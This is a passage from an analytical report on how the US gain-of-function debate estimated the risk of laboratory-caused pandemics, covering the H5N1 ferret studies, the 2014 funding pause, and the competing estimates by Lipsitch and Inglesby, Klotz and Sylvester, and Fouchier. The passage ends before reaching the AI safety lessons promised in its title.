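# Quantitative risk estimates in the US gain-of-function debate and their lessons for frontier AI safety frameworks

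## Gain-of-function research and how the risk of a laboratory pandemic is calculated

In this report, gain-of-function research means laboratory work expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Biologists also use the phrase for any experiment that gives an organism a new ability, and most such experiments are uncontroversial. The dispute concerns a small group of studies, mainly on influenza viruses, whose products might start a pandemic if they escaped. Between 2014 and 2016 the US government tried to decide whether to keep funding these studies, partly by calculating their risk, and the published estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Companies that build advanced AI systems now face a similar problem, because they have to set limits on the risk of catastrophes that have never happened.

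The microbes at issue are potential pandemic pathogens, which are likely to spread efficiently among people and to cause serious disease. The epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, added the conditions that people have no existing immunity to the microbe and that it differs genetically from anything now in circulation. An accident with such a strain would add to the natural risk of pandemics.

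### The H5N1 ferret studies

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. It hardly ever passed between people, which was the main comfort for health officials. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told an influenza meeting in Malta about his group's work on a contagious form of the virus, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. His modified H5N1 could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because influenza in ferrets resembles the human disease. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result.

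Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so the finding was a warning that it might do so in nature. Two laboratories also now held such viruses, along with written accounts of how to make them. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on risky biological research, recommended in December 2011 that the journals print the conclusions and leave out the methods. Its chair, Paul Keim, admitted in CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) that nobody knew how dangerous the results were, "but we know they're going in a direction that's very dangerous".

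The board changed its mind three months later, after the two teams had revised their manuscripts. Members backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) include both sides' reasons. Although all 18 members had read the same manuscript, the majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not appear to yield a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne between ferrets, and the minority thought they did. When experts with the full data disagree about what an experiment has made, any later estimate of how many people it might kill is uncertain from the start.

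Meanwhile, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had voluntarily agreed in January 2012 to pause their work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. They argued for resuming because a transmissible H5N1 might emerge in nature anyway.

Supporters of the research say that knowing which genetic changes let a bird virus spread among mammals could help surveillance teams pick out dangerous strains early and help manufacturers prepare vaccines before a pandemic begins. They also say the research adds to basic knowledge of how influenza moves from one species to another. Lipsitch and Galvani doubted the practical claims. They pointed out that vaccine developers have made many vaccines without a detailed molecular understanding of transmission, and that most of the H5N1 sequences from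 birds in the main US public database were over eight months old when they appeared there. They also argued that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions.

### Accidents and the funding pause

The debate in 2011 and 2012 was mostly about publication and terrorism, but by 2014 it had shifted to accidents. Several speakers noted this shift at the workshop on which the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) is based. The shift made it look feasible to calculate the risk, because laboratories have a patchy record of accidents, while nobody has a comparable record of people stealing or copying pandemic viruses.

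Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), with BSL-4 the strictest. At BSL-2, access is restricted and staff wear gowns, gloves and eye protection. BSL-3 adds airflow controls and respirators, and BSL-4 adds positive-pressure suits and a chemical shower. Both ferret teams worked at an enhanced form of BSL-3. Rebecca Moritz of the University of Wisconsin told the workshop that Kawaoka's suite was essentially a BSL-4 laboratory without the suits and the shower. Risk estimates can differ widely depending on whether the estimator applies accident rates from ordinary high-containment laboratories to a suite like that.

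Three safety lapses at federal laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax samples from a BSL-3 laboratory to BSL-2 laboratories without confirming that the bacteria were dead. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Thomas Frieden told Congress that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 employees, though he thought it very unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax. The FDA (2016) later reported that on 1 July, workers clearing out a building on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus found cardboard boxes containing six vials labelled as smallpox virus and 321 other unclaimed vials.

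In the third case, a CDC scientist contaminated a culture of a milder bird flu with H5N1 in January 2014. In March the agency unknowingly shipped the mixture to a poultry laboratory, where chickens unexpectedly died. The CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) reconstructed the day of the contamination from door and freezer records. The scientist had at most 51 minutes for work that needed at least 90, and was hurrying to a noon meeting. The poultry laboratory reported the problem on 23 May, but the CDC's senior leadership did not hear of it until 9 July.

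None of these accidents is known to have infected anyone, and none involved a gain-of-function experiment. But they showed that skilled people in well-equipped laboratories skip steps, and that news of a mistake can take weeks to reach senior managers. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cited the incidents as the reason for reassessing risks and benefits.

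On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make certain viruses more pathogenic, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Testing of natural strains could continue unless it was likely to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The government also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

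Lipsitch called the pause "excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall called it a knee-jerk reaction, and asked how anyone could judge what a project might be "reasonably anticipated" to do when viruses mutate all the time. The NSABB was to draft recommendations, and the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, was to hold a conference where scientists could criticise the draft. The government hoped to have a new policy within a year and wanted methods for the "objective and rigorous assessment" of risks and benefits, so the debate shifted to quantitative estimates.

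### Three factors multiplied together

Nearly every estimate in the dispute rests on one multiplication:

**Expected fatalities per laboratory-year = probability of a laboratory-acquired infection × probability that the infection spreads out of control × deaths if it does**

A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year. A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a worker catches through laboratory work. Accident estimates concentrate on this route because a worker can leave the building without knowing they are infected. The death toll is the number of people infected worldwide multiplied by the case-fatality ratio, which is the share of people with the disease who die of it.

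The probability of spread, the least intuitive of the three, depends heavily on R0, the average number of people one case infects in a population without immunity. An R0 above 1 makes a pandemic possible, but the infection can still die out by chance after the first few cases. If each case of a virus infects either nobody or four other people, with equal odds, its R0 is 2, yet half of all introductions end with the first person and a little over half die out without an epidemic. Lipsitch and Galvani cited model estimates of 5% to 60% for the chance that one infected influenza lab worker starts an outbreak.

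Precautions outside the laboratory change this factor too. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated a pathogen resembling the original COVID-19 virus, with an R0 of about 2. One infected worker led to an outbreak of at least 50 people in 42% of runs. Testing laboratory staff weekly cut that to 20–30%, depending on how good the test was and how quickly infected people isolated.

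Here is a full case with invented round numbers. Suppose that:

- a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of infecting a worker;
- an infected worker has a 1 in 10 chance of starting a pandemic;
- the pandemic infects one billion people and kills 1% of them, or 10 million.

The yearly chance of a pandemic from this laboratory is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by 10 million deaths gives expected fatalities of 1,000 per laboratory-year. (The first published figures, in 2014, ran from 2,000 to 1.4 million.)

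The figure of 1,000 expected fatalities a year is an average over 10,000 years, 9,999 with no pandemic deaths and one with 10 million. It is useful for comparing activities, but it treats a tiny chance of an enormous disaster as equal to a steady loss of 1,000 lives a year. People can reasonably judge the chance of disaster to be worse than the steady loss, or less bad.

The same result looks far less alarming as a return period, the average time between events. When the yearly probability is small, the return period is one divided by that probability, which gives 10,000 years for the invented laboratory. The pandemic is still as likely in the first year as in any other. With twenty such laboratories, the return period falls to 500 years.

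Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, set out the general rule for adding up risk over a whole research programme. If *p* is the yearly probability for one laboratory, the chance of at least one event among *N* laboratories in *Y* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *Y*)

If twenty of the invented laboratories work for ten years, that makes 200 laboratory-years, and the chance that they cause at least one pandemic is about 2%. So "once in 10,000 years" and "one chance in fifty over the next decade" can describe the same accident rate, the first for one laboratory and the second for twenty. To interpret either figure, a reader needs to know how many laboratories it covers.

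All of these are statements of absolute risk, meaning the probability or expected harm of an activity per unit of time or work. Relative risk is the risk of one activity divided by that of a chosen comparison. If the same laboratory working on an ordinary flu strain had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of starting a pandemic, the modified strain's relative risk would be 10. Ratios are useful because unknowns shared by both activities cancel. If workers catch both strains equally often, for example, the relative risk can be calculated without knowing the infection rate. But a tenfold increase may be trivial or intolerable, depending on the absolute risk of the comparison activity. The assessment that the government later commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific relied mainly on relative risk.

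Because the formula multiplies three factors, two analysts who differ tenfold on each, all in the same direction, reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. The formula also does not account for theft, deliberate release, the misuse of published results or the benefits of the research.

### What a record of no infections proves

Most laboratories have had no infections to count, but statisticians can still put an upper limit on the infection rate. Under the rule of three, if an event occurs zero times in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, which is very close to 3/*n* once *n* is above 30 or so. Drug researchers use the rule routinely. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the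 emergency setting* applied it at the planning stage, calculating that zero cases of liver trouble among 1,250 patients on a painkiller would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

If ten laboratories each work for ten years without an infection, they accumulate 100 laboratory-years, and the upper limit on the infection rate is 3% a year, thirty times the rate in the invented case above. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 laboratory-years without an infection. Ten years without an infection at a single laboratory is weak evidence of a low rate, because the exact formula still allows a yearly rate of up to 26%.

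The true rate may be far lower than the limit, and a virologist with better equipment and stricter training than average has good reason to think it is. But that lower estimate rests on a judgement about the equipment and training, because the clean record is too short to support it.

A record of zero infections may also be wrong. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, told the National Academies workshop that a laboratory that claims never to have had an infection may never have investigated or reported one. She gave an estimate that people recognise the cause of only about 20% of laboratory-acquired infections. Missing an infection distorts the risk calculation more than missing a side effect distorts a drug trial, because undetected infections are the most likely to reach the public.

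Similar reasoning applies to the probability that a laboratory infection spreads. Rob Weyant of the CDC told the same workshop that US laboratories filed 1,059 reports of releases of dangerous pathogens and toxins between 2005 and 2012. Ten led to infections, with no evidence that any reached the general public. Ten trials are too few for the rule of three, but the exact calculation is still consistent with a chance of spread as high as 26% per infection. That limit is of little use for influenza, because most of the dangerous pathogens in such laboratories do not pass easily from person to person, as Lipsitch noted in *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent*, a 2015 article for Scientific American.

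## The 2014 estimates from laboratory accident records

Two months into the funding pause, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a physician who ran a health security centre in Baltimore, published the estimate at the centre of the dispute. Their paper, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), supported the pause. They wanted a quantitative assessment to replace "unquantified and unverifiable assurances that particular laboratories are safe", and offered their own calculation to illustrate how to begin one. They also sent it to the NSABB as a written comment, which appears in NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014). The calculation covers only experiments that create virulent, transmissible influenza strains.

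The corrected estimate is that one laboratory doing this work for a year has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic that kills between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. That amounts to 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

### How often workers become infected

The first accident record comes from the US programme that regulates "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release of them. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel, Miller and Weyant, 2012) reviews the 727 reports that the CDC received between 2004 and 2010. The reports included 11 laboratory-acquired infections, none fatal and none known to have spread to anyone else.

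Four of the 11 happened in BSL-3 laboratories. Over the seven years, an average of 292 registered facilities operated each year, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years. Dividing 4 by 2,044 gives a rate of about 0.2% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby used that single value, but with only four events, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5% a year.

According to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), ten of the 11 infections were bacterial and one was fungal. Applying the rate to influenza therefore assumes that people working with flu viruses infect themselves about as often as people working with quite different organisms.

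The second record covers the in-house laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) from 1982 to 2003. It appears in an appendix to the Department of Homeland Security's *NBAF Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2008), which concerned a planned laboratory for livestock diseases. Reviewers asked senior scientists how many people had worked in each laboratory and for how long, and checked their accounts against accident logs. They arrived at 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, during which three workers were infected, one with symptoms and two without. At 2,000 hours per full-time year, that is three infections in 317 worker-years, or about 1% per worker per year.

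Without the two silent infections, the rate would be 0.3%. But they are worth counting, because people can pass on influenza without feeling ill.

The two rates are further apart than they look, because one is per laboratory and the other is per worker. On the NIAID figures, a laboratory with five full-time staff would have an infection rate of about 5% a year, 25 times the select-agent rate. In the CDC's own summary, officials divided all 11 infections by the roughly 10,000 people with approved access each year and got 1.6 per 10,000 workers. CIDRAP News reported that they compared this favourably with illness rates of 15.9 to 22.3 per 10,000 in other research workplaces. The NIAID rate is about sixty times the CDC's. Some of that gap must come from what each group counted, since a person can have approved access and hardly ever enter the laboratory, while the NIAID reviewers tried to count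 hours of actual work. The comparison with other workplaces concerns the safety of staff, while the worry about pandemic viruses is mainly about the risk to people outside the laboratory.

### How often an infection spreads

For the second factor, Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a simulation in which an infected worker had about a 10% to 20% chance of starting a widespread outbreak. They then used the wider range of 5% to 60% from simpler models, which Lipsitch and Galvani had also cited.

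Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) ran the simulation for *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. They built a synthetic population of the Netherlands from census data and assigned each simulated person to a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. Then they infected one worker at a laboratory in Rotterdam, the city where Fouchier's group works, and followed the virus from person to person. They ran each scenario 1,000 times and counted an escape as contained if the disease died out within five months and caused fewer than 1,000 cases.

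If nobody intervened, the chance of an outbreak rose from about 25% at an R0 of 1.1 to more than 80% at an R0 above 2. The authors then added a vigorous response:

- health officials traced contacts and quarantined households, finding 60% of the people infected through home, school or work;
- they acted three days after the first warning;
- they closed the laboratory, and 90% of schools within 30 kilometres, for three weeks in the case of the schools.

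With all these measures in place, the chance of an outbreak stayed below 10% for viruses with an R0 under 1.5. More transmissible viruses were much harder to contain. Without containment, even the least transmissible virus in the study had more than a 20% chance of causing an outbreak, so the 10% to 20% figure already reflects a competent response.

In some runs, there was no response because nobody noticed the escape. If the first worker's colleagues and family show no symptoms, or don't report them, the virus can reach the wider population before anyone suspects the laboratory. For an R0 above 1.5, the escape went unnoticed in up to 5% of runs when officials could detect 60% of infected close contacts, and in up to 15% when they could detect 40%. At lower values of R0, an outbreak was three to five times less likely from a hypothetical laboratory in rural Wales than from one in London.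 Merler and colleagues did not model vaccines or antiviral drugs.

Real accidents offer only a rough check on these numbers. SARS is a closer comparison than the select agents, most of which seldom pass between people. The appendix from the Department of Homeland Security describes laboratory infections with SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Only the Beijing infections spread, and doctors there did not recognise them until one worker's mother fell ill. She died, and six other contacts caught the disease. One incident in three is within the 5% to 60% range, but a sample that small is consistent with many other rates.

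*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) has a longer list of 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, 80% of which led to cases in the community. That percentage almost certainly far overstates how often laboratory infections spread, because a leak that causes an outbreak is much more likely to be recorded than one that infects only one worker.

### The multiplication and its error

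Multiplying the infection rate by the chance of spread gives the yearly probability of a pandemic from one laboratory:

- low: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01%
- high: 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%, which Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded to 0.1%

This step treats a widespread outbreak as a global one. The stated justification was that nobody has ever stopped a readily transmissible influenza virus from spreading worldwide once it became widespread.

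For the death toll, they took the share of the world's population that past influenza pandemics infected, 24% to 38%, and applied it to 7 billion people. The case-fatality ratio ran from 1%, for a greatly weakened strain, to 60%, the approximate ratio among known human cases of H5N1:

- low: 24% × 7 billion × 1% = 16.8 million, or roughly 20 million
- high: 38% × 7 billion × 60% = 1.596 billion, or roughly 1.6 billion

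The article originally gave these totals as 2 million and 1.4 billion. The inputs were the same, so readers could have found the mistake by redoing the calculation. The lower total was too small by a factor of about eight and would have been right for a case-fatality ratio of 0.1%. Lipsitch and Inglesby corrected both totals in an erratum in February 2015.

Correcting the error changed only the upper end of the final range, which rose from 1.4 million to 1.6 million expected fatalities. The lower end was already right, because the article gave it as 2,000, which is correct for a 0.01% chance of 20 million deaths. The same chance of 2 million deaths would give 200. Rounding 0.12% to 0.1% had a larger effect than the error, since the upper end would otherwise be 1.9 million.

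They also ran the calculation on the NIAID data and reported 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker-year. Multiplying the unrounded inputs gives about 8,000 to 9.6 million.

The table shows how much each input adds to the spread of the select-agent estimate.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% | 12 |
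| Share of the world's population infected | 24% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Case-fatality ratio | 1% | 60% | 60 |

The case-fatality ratio contributes by far the most to the uncertainty. The four ratios multiply to about 1,100, though rounding shrinks the published range to a factor of 800. If the case-fatality ratio were known exactly, the remaining uncertainty would be a factor of 19. Better accident records can't reduce the uncertainty in the case-fatality ratio, because nobody can measure how deadly a new strain is in people until people catch it. The infection rate adds nothing to the range only because Lipsitch and Inglesby treated it as exact. Its confidence interval spans a factor of about nine, so including it would have widened the range considerably.

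The lower figure combines all the low inputs and the upper figure all the high ones, with no indication of how likely either combination is, so the range is not a confidence interval. The upper figure depends on a virus keeping the full lethality of H5N1 while infecting as many people as past pandemics did. Those pandemics were far less deadly, and people would probably take much more drastic precautions against a disease that killed most of those who caught it.

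### Why the figure may be too high or too low

Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge and modify their numbers, and listed reasons to raise or lower them. Several of the reasons would lower the estimates. Most of this research takes place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, which may be safer than the ordinary ones in the accident records. Vaccines and antiviral drugs for staff could make both infection and spread less likely. A strain that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, and if it does, it may kill fewer than 1% of those it infects. Researchers might also build genetic safeguards into a strain so that it grows poorly in human cells. Fouchier's rebuttal, published soon afterwards, relied heavily on the extra precautions.

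On the other hand, the research could spread to the many countries with weaker safety standards than the United States. The estimate also counts only deaths, leaving out non-fatal illness, economic losses, lost schooling and damage to the credibility of science. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted experts to assess theft and deliberate misuse separately, and noted that scientists have used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm before.

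Klotz and Sylvester caution that the select-agent rate is too low for BSL-3 laboratories. The four infections all happened at BSL-3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also include BSL-2 and BSL-4 facilities, because the CDC had not published separate counts. They asked the agency for the BSL-3 number and did not get it. If half the facilities were BSL-3, for instance, the BSL-3 rate would be 0.4%.

The same denominator has another problem, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The 292 are registered "entities", and one entity, such as a university, can contain several laboratories. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* reports 1,495 laboratories registered through the CDC in 2010, about five for each entity. That count mixes biosafety levels and includes some laboratories abroad, so it can't simply replace the 292. But it suggests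 that the "laboratory-year" in the estimate is closer to an organisation-year, and that the infection rate for a single laboratory could be several times lower than 0.2%. It is impossible to tell from the published counts whether the two problems cancel out.

### Estimates for a whole research programme

Other researchers had already used similar accident rates to estimate the risk if many laboratories did this work for years. Lynn Klotz, a physical biochemist, and Edward Sylvester, a science journalist, made the first of these estimates in 2012. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, Klotz searched the scientific literature for laboratories working on SARS or especially risky influenza strains, then took an escape rate from past incidents and a government risk assessment. In HuffPost's *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, he and Sylvester counted 42 such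 laboratories and put the chance of at least one escape at 80% within 12.8 years. This follows from a rate of 0.3% per laboratory per year, which also gives the 50% chance of an escape within five and a half years that Undark reports. Most escapes would not start a pandemic, and Klotz has since called these estimates out of date.

In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani considered a smaller programme of ten laboratories working for ten years. Using an infection risk of 0.2% per laboratory per year, they calculated a nearly 20% chance that at least one worker would become infected. They cited an estimate that such an infection would have at least a 10% chance of spreading widely, which puts the risk of a major outbreak from the whole programme at around 2%.

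Three months later Klotz and Sylvester used the same ten laboratories and ten years. They took the 0.2% rate from the four BSL-3 infections, which they said went undetected or unreported at the time, so the workers could have carried the infection home. They estimated a 1% to 30% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic, depending on R0, how the worker commuted and whether infected acquaintances went into quarantine. Together these inputs imply a 0.2% to 6% chance that the programme would cause a pandemic.

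They gave most prominence to a worst case of 27%, which used a rate of 2.4% a year instead of 0.2%. The higher rate came from the first official risk assessment of the planned livestock laboratory, by then intended for Manhattan, Kansas. That assessment implied a 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection during the building's 50-year life. At 2.4% a year, the chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories in ten years is 91%, and 30% of 91% is 27%.

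The last step mistakenly allows for only one escape, which makes the answer too low. At the assumed rate, the programme would average 2.4 escapes, each with its own 30% chance of starting a pandemic. Applying the formula correctly gives about 51%. The 2.4% figure is a greater weakness, because it describes a building for infected livestock and a virus that spreads among cattle and pigs. It isn't obvious how well it applies to a flu laboratory.

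The Department of Homeland Security also later cut its official estimate of the escape risk for the same building from 70% to 0.11% over 50 years. A National Research Council committee found that the new number depended on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". Klotz and Sylvester trusted the committee because it had no stake in the project. Even when experts had engineers' plans for a specific building, their estimates of the escape risk could differ by almost three orders of magnitude.

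The three 2014 papers that agree on 0.2% drew on overlapping evidence, so their agreement does little to confirm the rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same four infections as Klotz and Sylvester, and Lipsitch and Galvani cited Klotz and Sylvester's 2012 article as one of their sources for the rate. Klotz and Sylvester also said that the rate was consistent with SARS infections in Asian laboratories and with known escapes from BSL-4 laboratories in the Soviet Union and Britain, which is better evidence because it comes from different accidents.

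### Comparing research portfolios

Thousands of expected deaths a year could still be a risk worth taking if the research saved more lives than that. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought supporters should compare the benefits with what the same money and laboratory time could produce elsewhere, instead of only showing that an experiment produces something useful.

They proposed comparing two portfolios with the same budget. One includes experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens. The other spends those resources on safer virology, vaccines, treatments or surveillance. If the portfolio with the dangerous experiments has greater benefits, only the difference should be weighed against the extra risk, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to take the risk. Funding agencies already make such choices whenever they turn down a worthwhile proposal in favor of a better one.

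The comparison also addresses a common defence of basic research, that nobody can predict what it will lead to. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that dangerous experiments might have unforeseen benefits, but argued that the experiments replacing them might too. A supporter would need a reason to expect more such benefits from the dangerous ones, which is hard to give when the benefits are by definition unknown.

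Lipsitch and Galvani had drawn a similar test from research ethics. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Second World War, allows an experiment only if its importance justifies its risks and no other method could give the same results. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) notes that Lipsitch and his co-authors knew the Code was meant for research on human subjects, but thought its principles should extend to research that endangers the public.

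Lipsitch and Inglesby used surveillance as their main test case. They doubted that lists of mutations from the ferret experiments could reliably identify dangerous strains, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. Some mutations from the H5N1 experiments did not reliably have the same effect even in other H5N1 strains, and a well-known marker of virulence appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus without making it more virulent or more transmissible. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance, so there were no past successes to help judge whether the lists improved predictions.

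A stronger argument for the experiments was that they showed H5N1 could become transmissible between ferrets through a small number of mutations, which nobody could have proved conclusively without making such a virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this, but they saw no sign that the proof had changed anyone's preparations. Some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments and continued afterwards.

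The argument is persuasive about how to count benefits, but Lipsitch and Inglesby put no numbers on either portfolio. The argument also depends on the money going to good alternatives. The sums were modest, since the pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects with influenza, SARS, MERS or coronavirus in their titles. Some scientific questions may also have no safe substitute. Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that a full understanding of transmission in humans would eventually require work with whole viruses, though they thought researchers could begin with seasonal strains, to which people already have some immunity. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered the balance "evidently unfavorable" for making bird flu more transmissible, but left open whether it might be favorable for some of the other paused experiments.

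## Fouchier's recalculation and the reply to it

Ron Fouchier answered his critics in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, a letter that *mBio* printed alongside their reply. He started from the same accident reports that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used and concluded that his laboratory would cause a spreading infection less than once in 33 billion years.

Fouchier mainly objected that the 2014 estimates relied on average accident rates and ignored the precautions at his own laboratory. Ordinary BSL-3 laboratories handle viruses in open-fronted cabinets and rely on airflow to keep the virus inside. At Erasmus, all transmission work takes place in airtight cabinets at negative pressure, so a leak draws air inwards, and staff reach in through fixed gloves. They work in pairs when handling animals, wear masks and receive an H5N1 vaccine. Anyone who may have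 been exposed takes an antiviral drug at once and goes into quarantine.

Fouchier gave each precaution a numerical value. He calculated the infection rate per worker instead of per facility, dividing the four BSL-3 infections in the US reports by 70,000 worker-years (about 10,000 people with access to select agents each year over the seven years). He then used four steps to lower the estimated chance that a worker becomes infected, and three more to lower the chance that the infection spreads.

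| Step | Divide by | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Infections per worker-year** | | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 infections in 70,000 worker-years |
| No recorded viral infections | 4 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Fewer than 1 in 70,000 worker-years |
| Extra containment and training | 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Assumed |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 65% efficacy of flu vaccines in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | About 80% efficacy in studies of human and bird flu |
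| **Chance that an infection spreads** | | 5% to 60% | The 2014 estimates |
| Infected worker sheds less virus | 100 | 0.05% to 0.6% | Assumed, citing studies of vaccines and antivirals |
| Quarantine | 100 | 0.0005% to 0.006% | About 100 contacts in five days, cut to one or none |
| Virus less transmissible | 2 | 0.00025% to 0.003% | Chosen as a cautious value, citing ferret experiments |

Multiplying the two final results gives 3 × 10⁻¹² per worker-year at the top of the range. With ten workers, that is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per laboratory-year, or once in 33 billion years. The bottom of the range gives once in 400 billion years. Fouchier called the risk "negligible" because the planet is only about 5 billion years old.

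Fouchier did not estimate deaths, and he thought the death tolls in Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2014 paper were unrealistic. But combining his probabilities with those tolls gives between 0.00005 and 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's own range was 2,000 to 1.4 million as first published, and 2,000 to 1.6 million after their correction.

### Where the factor of ten million comes from

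The best-known 2014 figures are per laboratory and Fouchier's calculation is per worker, so a fair comparison needs a common basis. Per worker-year, the select-agent data and a 5% to 60% chance of spread give a probability between 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. Fouchier's range is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹², about 11 million times lower at both ends.

The gap per laboratory is wider, at a factor of about 40 million, because the average select-agent facility had 34 people with access and Fouchier's has ten. Starting from the NIAID rate of roughly 1% per full-time worker, the gap per worker grows to a factor of about two billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered that rate more relevant in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

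Three of Fouchier's seven reductions, for the absence of viral infections, the vaccine and the antiviral drugs, come from data and together lower the risk by a factor of about 60. The other four, for containment, shedding, quarantine and transmissibility, are numbers that he assumed or argued for. They lower the risk by a factor of 200,000, which is more than five of the seven orders of magnitude in his total reduction.

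The division is not exact. The figure of 100 contacts, for example, comes from a real survey, but the quarantine step also assumes that every infected worker is in quarantine before infecting anyone, and that a partner at home is no more likely to catch the virus than any other contact. *Use of Neuraminidase Inhibitors for Rapid Containment of Influenza* (Okoli, Otete and colleagues, 2014), which Fouchier cited for other steps, reports that 8.5% of household contacts who took no preventive drugs caught influenza. If one partner has an 8.5% chance of infection and then moves around normally, quarantining the worker reduces the risk of an outbreak about 12-fold.

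Some of the measured values are also uncertain. Okoli and colleagues found that preventive antivirals gave people 67% to 89% protection, but none of the studies that met their criteria concerned bird flu. For bird flu, Fouchier relied on *Effectiveness of Personal Protective Equipment and Oseltamivir Prophylaxis during Avian Influenza A* (te Beest, van Boven and colleagues, 2010), a study of people who culled poultry during a Dutch outbreak in 2003. Oseltamivir was 79% effective against infections that caused both eye symptoms and antibodies, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 97%. When the researchers counted everyone with antibodies, the figure fell to 46%. The lower figure may be more relevant to a laboratory escape, since workers who feel well are less likely to stay at home. Using it would cut the reduction attributed to the drug from 5-fold to about 2-fold.

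The 100-fold reduction in shedding has much less support. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that vaccination and prompt treatment together reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8. Okoli and colleagues' review includes one relevant study, of 1,547 households, which found an even smaller effect: treating the infected person within a day of the first symptoms protected 43% of the household contacts who would otherwise have fallen ill. Fouchier's staff would start treatment earlier, right after exposure, which should help, but the effect would have to be far larger to reach a factor of 100.

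### What the accident record can support

Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the first reduction, by a factor of 4, had no statistical basis. By the rule of three, seeing no viral infections in 70,000 worker-years is consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 70,000, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, so it does not show that the rate is below 1 in 70,000. That upper limit is only slightly below the rate Fouchier started from. Many of the worker-years also did not involve viruses. If only a quarter did, the upper limit would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, three times his starting rate.

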